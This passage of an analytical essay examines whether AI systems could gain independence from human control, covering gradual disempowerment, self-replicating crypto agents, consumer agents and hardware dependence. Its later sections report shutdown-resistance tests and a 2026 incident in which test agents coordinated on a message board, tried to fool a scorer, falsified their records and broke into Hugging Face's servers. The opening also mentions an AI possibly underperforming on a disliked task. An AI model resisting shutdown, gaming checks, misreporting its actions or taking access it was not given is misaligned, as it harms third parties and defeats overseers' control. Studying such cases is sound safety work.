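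Lundqvist presents this as anecdotal evidence that Claude does worse on tasks it dislikes. Claude said it had probably copied the clause from a common formula. In either case, the clause would have weakened the trained model's acceptance of control, and Lundqvist traced it only after the test results came out wrong.

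## The view that people will hand independence over

An operator could lose control of an AI system even if the system never resists. The operator might give it money, access and authority a little at a time, because each step saves work, until switching it off would do too much damage. Training the system to accept shutdown would not help then, because nobody would give the order to shut it down.

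### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. They think the second reason may matter more. People rarely notice how much this dependence protects them, because it has always been there.

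In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and pay for labour has made up about 60 per cent for more than a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for wages, and the buyer does too. If AI systems did most of the work, income would no longer go mainly to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably on investments or state payments but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AI operations outbid people for land and energy, and many people struggle to afford necessities.

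Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues trace public schooling and voting rights partly to that need. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. As a precedent for a government that needs its people less, they cite the rentier state, which gets its income from sources such as oil and can ignore its citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and pensioners keep their votes and benefits long after they stop working. Institutions can evidently protect people whose labour the state does not need, at least while it still needs other people's.

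Culture has a similar safeguard, since an idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with them. AI systems that write, spread and read material could keep such an idea going. A small early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile persona that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies then adopted the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

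Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to correct the economy, or on voters to correct governments, can move the problem elsewhere. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. People can then afford food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. The companies that profit from automation also have more money for lobbying.

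This argument does not require any AI system to seek power, or even to disobey. People would still own the machines and could cut off the electricity, so the systems would not be independent in the strict sense. But people could no longer shut them down without intolerable consequences.

### Competition and supervision

The handover depends on companies feeling pressure to supervise less. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how this could happen. In its scenario, a company checks its AI system's work carefully at first, then drops the checks to save money after months or years without needing to correct anything. It later replaces detailed instructions with open-ended goals and gives the system a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to those that do.

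An example with invented numbers shows why a good record undermines supervision. Suppose checking an agent's work costs a company $4 a task and prevents mistakes that cost it $1,000 each. If the unchecked agent makes one such mistake in every 200 tasks, checking prevents $5 of losses a task, so it is worthwhile. If a better model makes only one in 500, checking prevents $2 of losses, and a company that keeps doing it is $2 a task worse off than rivals that stop. Now suppose each mistake also costs outsiders $2,000. Checking the better model then prevents $6 of losses a task in total, so it is still worthwhile overall, but the company has a financial reason to continue only if it must pay for the outsiders' losses.

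Hendrycks also argues that competition would change the systems themselves. Natural selection requires that members of a population differ, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some versions spread more than others. AI systems meet these conditions, because companies build many kinds, develop new ones from old ones and imitate whatever sells. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law", so it will tend to earn more. Agents will also last longer if they become part of something essential, such as a power grid. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, without implying any intention. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the less obvious example of an AI that helps people develop more intelligent successors that happen to be harder to understand.

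However, AI systems currently spread when people choose them, and people can choose obedient ones. Farmers bred docile cattle in the same way. Hendrycks's argument is most convincing where buyers cannot tell whether a system is obedient, or where the harm falls on somebody else. He accepts that unprecedented coordination between companies and countries could stop the process he describes.

### Automaton and other deliberate attempts

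Some developers have tried to make agents independent. Qu and colleagues list several partial attempts, including Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, where agents reproduce and compete. Most such projects have relied on issuing meme coins (joke cryptocurrencies), so a change in one platform's rules could end their income.

The best-known attempt of 2026 is Automaton. CryptoRank reported that its creator, Sigil Wen, announced on 17 February an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Automaton is open-source software from Wen's project Conway. AI Explorer describes its design in *Automaton*. Each agent has a cryptocurrency wallet and pays for its own computing. An agent with plenty of credit uses a leading model. When credit runs low, it switches to a cheaper model and drops less important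 tasks. When credit is almost gone, it works only on finding income, and it stops when credit reaches zero.

An agent with surplus money can rent another machine, fund a new wallet, write instructions for a copy and leave the copy to run. The two can exchange messages, but the parent does not control the copy. Every descendant inherits three fixed rules. It must never harm people, even to survive. It may earn money only through honest work that others willingly pay for. It must not deny being an AI, and its creator keeps the right to audit it.

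AI Explorer regards these rules as closer to a social contract than a technical guarantee. The design also works against them, because agents that earn more can make more copies. If one agent interpreted "honest work" loosely and earned more as a result, its descendants would outnumber those of a stricter agent. This would be a small-scale case of the selection Hendrycks describes, but nobody has documented it in Automaton.

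More than 18,000 agents registered within a few days of the launch. AI Explorer gives no figures for how much they earned, how long they lasted or how many copied themselves. Registrations show little about independence, since a person can start an agent by typing four commands. The agents also still depended on suppliers. They rented machines from Conway's cloud service and used models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, whose makers could refuse to serve them.

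Two days after the announcement, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs", in a post that ForkLog quotes. He meant the distance between what people value and what AI systems decide. For now, he wrote, this means "generating slop instead of solving useful problems for people". He feared that with much more powerful AI, a longer distance could lead to a bad, irreversible outcome for humanity.

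Wei Dai of the investment firm 1kx replied that blocking such projects was futile because models would keep getting stronger, and that it was better to build the platform and shape it. This may be a good reason to run experiments, but it does not address Buterin's objection to this design, because a platform's owner can shape agents only while they depend on the platform, and Automaton's stated aim was to make agents that need no human.

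### Why a creator might give up control

Qu and colleagues explain why some developers might give up control of an agent even though doing so can cost them its profits. An agent that can move between suppliers by itself keeps earning when one platform suspends its account or changes the rules, so a developer who takes only a share of the earnings may still make more money over time.

Other developers may not be interested in profit. Qu and colleagues compare them with the creators of Bitcoin, the World Wide Web and the free-software project GNU, who released their work as experiments. Someone planning fraud has another reason to make an agent independent, because an agent that runs without its creator is harder to trace to anyone. Such an agent might also be able to get physical tasks done, since a platform called RentaHuman already lets agents hire people for them.

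### What users have handed over so far

Ordinary users have given agents far more money than these experiments involved, and for more everyday reasons. Meta launched Muse, a personal agent for adults, in the United States on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it can open a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up. A quarter of them used it every day, most commonly for shopping, and the average purchase was over $200. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) adds that Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week.

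OpenAI's Dots go further by staying on all the time. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that each have their own computer and "take on ongoing responsibility" for goals the user sets. Until December, users needed a $100 monthly subscription. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that OpenAI then opened Dots to $20 subscribers and to Europe after cutting the computing they need. The newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. As agents get cheaper, more people will be able to delegate work they now do themselves.

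Users still closely control what Dots AI agents spend. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a payment service that hides the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items and the total, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. But *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users to delegate more of this process over time.

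Matt Robb, an early Muse user, asked his agent to handle a listing on Facebook Marketplace. It agreed a price with a buyer, shared his address and arranged a pickup, and he did not realise that anyone was coming. Sood (2026) reported in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Meta was investigating whether Muse had gone beyond its permissions. If it had stayed within them, the case fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument better, because Robb would have given away more authority than he was keeping track of.

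These agents have no independence, because a user can disconnect an account and Meta or OpenAI can end the service. So far, the company gains more influence than the agent. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale, and if customers stop visiting shops' websites, Meta will influence which sellers they find. Evidence from late 2026 gives less support to Kulveit and colleagues' worry that people will lose power to AI systems than to the more familiar worry that a few companies will gain power over everyone else.

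### Whether people could take it back

Some institutions refuse to deal with agents. 葉 (2026) reported in *Meta AI助理Muse購物傳超收費用 潛在風險引金融界警惕* that JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had barred outside agents such as Muse from customers' accounts because he considered the risk too high. Some retailers also ban agents. But the financial industry is exploring ways for customers to bring their own agents, within limits that each company sets. Meta is developing a standard for agents to deal with businesses, and its finance chief, Susan Li, expects more businesses to join once agents have shown that they can operate safely.

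Hendrycks's history of web browsers supports both sides. Microsoft required Internet Explorer for some websites and prevented users from removing it, yet people switched to better browsers when they appeared. A dominant program can therefore lose its position. But hardly anyone stopped using browsers altogether. Competition between AI companies may likewise protect people from any one agent without making them less dependent on agents in general.

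Going back also requires people who can still do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to stop training people, and people to stop learning skills, as soon as automation looks likely. A company that replaced its accountants last year could rehire them. If every company replaced its accountants and students stopped choosing accountancy, that option would disappear within a generation, even though each company could still switch its agents off. Keeping some people in practice would preserve the option, but a company that pays for this alone is at a disadvantage against its competitors.

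*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This criticism is fair for the most extreme outcomes, because an economy that could no longer feed its workers might also fail to build data centres, and the breakdown could give people time to act. It applies less to relative disempowerment, in which the economy keeps growing and few people see a reason to intervene.

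Another way to keep control is to make someone legally responsible for each agent. A company that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to keep supervising it. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide to proceed against the developers of a chatbot. The rules for everyday losses are less settled. Bramwell (2026) calls the legal protection for an agent's financial mistakes "murky" in *Can You Get Your Money Back*.

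Liability works less well when the creator is anonymous or has lost control. Qu and colleagues discuss giving self-sovereign agents a limited legal status, like a company's, so that courts could fine them, require insurance and seize their funds. They would also hold liable the people who enable or profit from an agent, because its legal status could otherwise shield them. Courts would find it difficult to seize funds that an agent kept in a cryptocurrency wallet, but they would have more success with the cloud companies and model providers that the agent pays.

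Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the handover directly, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. ChatGPT Wallet added nothing to the second measure at its launch, because a person had to approve every purchase. Unsupervised spending would start to rise if OpenAI let users skip the approval.

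## The view that AI will stay dependent on people

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect people to stay in control of AI, because companies, banks and regulators hand over authority slowly and can refuse to hand it over at all. For example, people at OpenAI will decide whether its agents may buy things without a user's approval. A second argument is that AI systems depend on mines, chip plants and power stations, all of which people operate and repair. AI would still depend on people in this way even if every institution handed over its authority.

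### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades and under human direction. They distinguish a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or how far it can change its surroundings. People who fear losing control of AI argue that rising capability gives systems more power, and that enough power puts them beyond control. Those who expect superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can stop more capable systems from gaining power, so they focus on making powerful systems want the right things. Narayanan and Kapoor think capability will probably keep rising indefinitely, and they would limit the systems' power. Claudius, for example, became more capable with each newer model, but it still had only the money and tools that its operators gave it.

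Most of the limits Narayanan and Kapoor propose come from ordinary engineering and computer security. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its task requires. A circuit breaker automatically stops the program when it passes a set threshold, and designers can make the program's actions reversible. Like revoking an agent's keys, these measures don't require a supervisor as intelligent as the system. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that asking a person to approve every action would work well. They think the person usually ends up approving actions without checking them, or the company loses business to a less careful rival.

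They also expect people to give AI systems more access only as the systems prove reliable. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it, long before anyone trusted it with a factory. The self-driving car industry offers some support for this view. The cautious Waymo leads the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

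This filter catches systems that misbehave early, but it could miss one that behaves well until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem" and expect AI to help detect it. That looks optimistic given Lindsey's report on how poorly alignment training often generalises. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission because an army at war may have strong reasons to delegate quickly.

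Their deepest disagreement with Yampolskiy is about intelligence. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with AI, and they expect few real tasks to resemble chess, where a human partner adds almost nothing. They predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters most here because, if it is wrong, a system could persuade people to give it the power they were supposed to withhold.

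### Fast progress, slow organisations

Even willing organisations take time to change. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors made little difference to productivity statistics. Factory owners saw large gains only after they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing itself for a few hours, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of driving in gradually harder conditions, because letting them learn by crashing would have been too dangerous.

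In April 2025 they wrote that they had not seen rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, and that the rate of adoption was worth watching. Meta's Muse has since spread rapidly. This is some evidence against their view because Muse spends real money, though shopping is less consequential than driving.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, set out a version of this view that makes more allowance for rapid progress. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they expect its effects to be limited by how fast people and organisations can change. In their view, many AI executives ignore these human and organisational bottlenecks, and so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slower AI progress as the main way to keep people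 safe. They think others recognise the bottlenecks but treat existing professions and rules as fixed.

Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs faster but clinical trials take years. They accept this and then ask how to speed up the trials without making them less safe. That is sensible for medicine, but it complicates the case for lasting dependence, since the bottleneck protects people only while it remains. They therefore put more weight on resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover, than on delay.

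They also report a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading agents produced. Running an independent business is also open-ended, so while the gap lasts, it would hold back an agent that had to find its own customers and suppliers.

*AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a continuation of earlier technologies. The comparison with electricity is incomplete because factory owners had to work out for themselves how to use electric motors, whereas an AI system can help plan its own adoption.

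### From quartz to a running data centre

The physical argument starts from the chain of work that a self-sufficient AI population would have to take over. Cotra traces this chain from quartz mines to power stations. In the chip plants, lithography machines use light to project circuit patterns onto thin silicon discs called wafers, and other machines etch the patterns into them.

Machines already do much of the work at several of these stages, but people do the rest. In his published debate with Cotra, Timothy B. Lee supposes that chip plants have already automated most of their routine work. The plants still need staff on the night shift because machines break down, and the staff need to know which settings on a particular machine prevent which fault. Lee also thinks robots can't finish some scattered jobs outside the plants, such as the last 1 per cent of the work at a remote mine.

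Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people. Nobody has mapped the whole chain, and she would like someone to do it and track the number over time. The number affects how much safety the dependence provides. An AI system that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people might coerce them or find willing helpers, but doing the same with tens of millions would be more like governing a country.

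According to The Sociable, RAND, an American research organisation, set four conditions for an AI system to be a true extinction threat. The system would have to have human extinction as a goal, gain access to key physical systems, deceive people, and be able to survive without human maintainers.

### How long chips would last without repair

Published failure rates allow a rough estimate of how long a fleet of chips would last if people stopped maintaining it. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* takes its rate from the training of Meta's Llama 3.1. Over 54 days, 419 failures interrupted training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, or about one failure for every 50,000 hours that a chip ran.

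Now suppose that 100,000 such chips run without maintenance and that each failure removes one chip for good. A year has 8,760 hours, so the failure rate is 8,760/50,000, or about 0.175 per chip per year. The number still working after t years is

N(t) = 100,000 × e^(−0.175t)

About 84,000 chips would remain after one year, half after four years, and 17,000 after ten.

This is too pessimistic about the chips, because many of the interruptions came from software bugs, cables and other causes. Faulty chips caused 148 of them and the chips' memory another 72, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. *Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, a compilation meant for planning data centres in orbit, where nobody can replace a chip, estimates that 4 per cent of chips fail permanently each year, with a range of 2.5 to 6 per cent. It found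 no source that reports this rate directly. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher hardware failure rates at IBM, of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures requiring repair by the vendor.

| What counts as a loss | Rate | Time until half the fleet is gone | Share left after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's hardware failures, if nobody repairs any | 2–5% a month | 1–3 years | 9% to under 1% |
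| Every interruption in Meta's training run | About 0.175 a year | 4 years | 17% |
| Permanent chip failures only (estimate) | 4% a year | 17 years | 66% |

The calculation assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, which is unlikely over decades, and that software can work around a dead chip. If each dead chip disabled a whole server of eight, half the fleet would be out of service in about two years, even at the lowest failure rate in the table. However, Microsoft's cloud service kept one generation of Nvidia chips running for nine years, though it had technicians available.

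Microsoft has also tried doing without technicians. In 2018 it lowered a sealed data centre to the seabed and left it there for two years. *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* (Tom's Hardware) reports that 6 of the centre's 855 servers failed, compared with 8 of 135 in a parallel trial on land. In such a centre, Microsoft would take failed servers offline and replace all the servers about every five years. People on land still monitored the equipment and supplied its electricity.

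The systems around the chips are a weaker point. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of records from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois with 1,168 AI chips. The whole system went down eight times, twice for maintenance. Of the six unplanned outages, network faults caused three, file system errors caused two, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused one. None resulted from a chip failure. At that rate, if nobody could recover it from an outage, a system like Delta would stop after about 143 days on average, with nearly all its chips still working.

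An agent with the right access could handle some of this itself. Cui and colleagues describe a memory error that persisted for 17 days because nobody was monitoring for it, and software can monitor continuously. An agent could also restart a file system, but it would need a robot to repair a power line. The argument from dependence is also a little weaker because the chips decline slowly. An AI system that kept its electricity and network would have years rather than weeks to find a substitute for human repair crews.

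### Cotra and Lee on when machines could manage alone

Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon a self-sufficient AI population will exist. Cotra thinks one might exist within five years, and more likely than not within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee bases much of this on robots he has written about. Six years before the debate, he watched small wheeled robots from the company Starship deliver lunches at George Mason University and thought they would soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no obvious breakthrough. Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of driving situations correctly ten years ago, but the remaining 1 per cent took far longer than people could predict.

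Lee has two objections to today's humanoid robots. Their hands lack the dense touch sensors and fine control that let a person pick something up without crushing it. The robots also wear out. A prototype may cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. Lee expects companies to prefer cheaper specialised machines, such as an arm bolted to the floor, and to employ a person to bring it parts.

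Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their control software. Manufacturers already make thousands of humanoid robots, perhaps tens of thousands, and better software could make them useful. She concedes that hands may be a limit, and would like to know whether anyone could build a good one for $100 million.

Suppose factories make 10,000 humanoid robots this year and double their output every year. They will have made about 10 million after ten years, 100 million after a little over 13, and a billion after about 17. Cotra has millions of robots in mind, which this growth would produce within her ten years. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion robots, which is also consistent with yearly doubling. They differ less about how fast production can grow than about how many robots are needed and whether a robot worth mass-producing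 exists yet.

Wear has a limited effect on these totals while output doubles every year. Half of all the robots ever made are then less than a year old, so half would still be working even if each lasted only a year. But few customers would buy a robot that needed a new elbow motor every week, so frequent breakdowns might prevent the doubling from ever starting.

People who hold this view argue that much of the skill AI would need has never been written down. Lee thinks that if every employee in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the world's chip plants could take decades. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that organisations in general rely on so much unwritten knowledge that AI may have to learn some tasks separately in each one.

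Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on the specialised work of chip plants because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and by trial and error. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, she adds that automated AI research should produce systems that need far less data to learn a skill, including mining and chip making. Lee's thought experiment probably overstates the difficulty for Cotra's scenario, since it removes the experts overnight, whereas she expects AI systems to have worked beside them for years. The thought experiment is harder to dismiss for rare faults that only a few people have ever had to fix.

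It is unclear whether automating the plants would pay. Lee doubts that a plant would run much faster without its staff, so the main saving might be their wages. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more plants. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, already can't produce as many as AI companies want, and new plants elsewhere struggle to find trained workers. Lee agrees that more plants would be profitable, but suspects that the Taiwanese engineers' knowledge is what is scarce, and that this knowledge also makes their work hard to automate.

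Cotra expects the AI industry to take no more than a couple of years to adopt AI systems once they have the necessary abilities, because its companies like new technology, sell little that is heavily regulated, and could buy suppliers that refuse to automate. This is plausible for AI laboratories and chip designers, but less so for the mines and electricity companies that a self-sufficient AI population would also need. Those businesses need permits and keep equipment for decades.

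Cotra also allows that very capable AI systems might do without humanoid robots by directing laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but thinks such a technology could take decades to develop. This possibility accounts for part of the difference between their forecasts, and counting humanoid robots will not resolve that part.

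Cotra and Lee agree more on what evidence would change their minds. Both would watch the number and quality of humanoid robots that companies make, and Lee would pay particular attention to their cost and ease of repair. Cotra would push her forecast back if general-purpose robotics made no progress for two or three years. If robotics advanced rapidly but companies made few humanoids, Lee would take that as a sign that people will keep an essential role.

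### Robots building robots

If machines could do all the work of making more machines, physical growth might be very fast. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, assumes an AI that can do any remote job at a competitive price, and no other new technology. He argues that such an AI could also operate robots. He discusses the result in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*.

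Binder uses the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with data on the equipment each one held. He applies a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy with these needs could grow if it also manufactured its own workers. He finds that its output would double roughly every year.

A made-up economy with $100 worth of machines shows how robots could speed up growth. Each year the machines produce $80 of goods after paying for materials. People consume $64 of that, and $13 replaces worn-out machines. The remaining $3 buys additional machines, so the economy grows by 3 per cent a year and doubles in about 23 years. Reinvesting more would achieve little, because nobody would be free to operate the extra machines. If robots could operate them, the economy could spend all $67 left after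 replacements on additional machines, grow by 67 per cent a year and double in about 16 months.

Binder's model accounts for some of the obvious obstacles to growth. With construction delays, the economy still doubles in well under two years, and if people consume half the output, it doubles every 20 months. Mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so much higher mineral prices would slow growth very little. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years. Growth would also start more slowly, because today's economy has few robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. The first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years.

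These results concern what would happen once capable AI and usable robots existed, so they can't establish when both will exist. But Binder offers evidence that hardware is not the obstacle. Operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. This partly answers Lee's objection about hands, since a machine under skilled control can already do delicate work.

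It is a weaker answer to the objection that robots wear out. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would earn back its price in six weeks. One that failed for good after a week would have earned back only about $5,000. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, which is below Binder's figure, but a robot's price does not show how long it will last.

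By his account, robots had modest abilities by August 2026. Systems trained on recordings of people operating robots remotely could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models could steer robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. These are real advances in general-purpose control, but such systems are still far from being able to replace a part in a lithography machine or restore power after a storm.

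Binder thinks slow adoption could delay the growth but not prevent it, and says that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor had already questioned that comparison. About 40 per cent of American adults took up generative AI within two years of its mass-market release, against 20 per cent within three years for the PC, but a PC cost far more and the figures don't measure how many hours people use either. Binder also argues that a few years of delay hardly matter when nobody knows whether the necessary AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. A few years could still matter a great deal to people who have to prepare for it.

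He also considers what would happen if machines could do only 19 of every 20 tasks. Workers freed from those 19 could move to the remaining one, and production could grow about twentyfold before labour ran short. That shift would be harder in a case like Lee's remote mines, because the freed workers would have to be in the right places with the right skills. Even if it went smoothly, the larger economy would still depend on people. If the remaining task were repairing the power grid, for example, the robots would stop soon after the repair crews stopped working.

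## Whether present systems take what they were not given

No AI system runs a mine or a power station by itself, but agents on a computer network can already try to get information, passwords and processing time. If Omohundro and Bostrom are right, capable agents should do this unasked whenever it helps them reach a goal. By the end of 2026, some agents had clearly taken things that nobody had given them. It is harder to establish why, because an agent might steal a password because it has a general drive for resources, because it pursues its task too aggressively, or because training rewarded similar behaviour.

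### The shutdown tests of 2025

The early evidence mostly concerned shutdown. Palisade Research, an American nonprofit that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple maths problems on a computer they could control. Partway through, the models saw a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model disabled the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade also instructed it to allow itself to be shut down, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

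Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the prompt gave o3 conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and didn't rank them. When they specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, o3 stopped interfering with it. They concluded that the model had been trying to finish its work, which doesn't require a wish to survive.

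Palisade then tested more models with clearer wording. *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, up to 97 per cent of the time in one set-up. Ambiguous instructions therefore can't explain every case. But small changes in wording had large effects, and in the basic scenario the shutdown always interrupted unfinished maths problems, so a model trying to finish them would have behaved the same way as one trying to stay switched on.

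### A test with impossible tasks

A much larger case followed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent is given a known flaw in a program and has to use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters called a flag.

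OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its products. The agents also ran without the products' standing instructions or automatic review of risky actions. Instead, OpenAI relied on isolating each agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment with no direct internet connection and no approved way to contact the other agents.

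Many of the tasks had no known solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and the ExploitGym paper estimates that the named flaw cannot be exploited in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs. Some agents had budgets large enough to keep working for days. Most of the agents later involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and did not intend to release. About 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public with more safeguards.

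### The message board

The agents could install software from a shared internal service, where they noticed traces of one another. In May, during training, an agent that was missing a file left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and added their own. OpenAI replaced the service with a clean copy in early July. On 8 July, an agent in the new test decided that its task was impossible and started another message board by posting a request for ideas.

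METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. About 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July, a small fraction of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

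Within hours, these agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the named flaw. Over the following days, they put most of their effort into trying to fool this scorer. They tried to find out how it worked, replace the programs under attack with easier ones, and falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain falsified entries, all of them small experiments as far as METR could tell.

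METR understands that OpenAI had never set up the check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

One agent coordinated much of the work and handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that were low on budget to take part in experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. When one volunteer hesitated, another agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds of agents.

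### Inside Hugging Face

The agents thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier test runs that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them on the board. The next day, agents got into the company's servers. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and more than 90 per cent of them joined it. About 700 agents took part in total.

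By 13 July, the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure, read private data and copied four private code repositories. They also stored files in an account belonging to a user of another company and took over an environment a customer had rented from the cloud provider Modal.

The agents used the rented environment mainly for its internet connection, so the incident is strong evidence that agents will take information and access, but much weaker evidence that they will take compute.

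### Nine days before OpenAI knew

OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the first message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to similar activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over the shared software service. OpenAI blocked the weakness the agents had used and resumed cyber testing two days later. Its incident response leaders still did not realise how important the communication between agents was.

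Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its own data. On 19 July, agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems set off an alert. Some of the activity that day came from another unreleased model in the same family as GPT-6 Astra. That model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

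On 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, investigators tracing the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI said the next day that it was responsible, and later admitted that it could have responded sooner based on some early signals.

### The reasons agents gave

METR used an AI model to sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour for joining. Most of these agents gave more than one reason.

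| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| To explore an opportunity | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program under attack | 25 |
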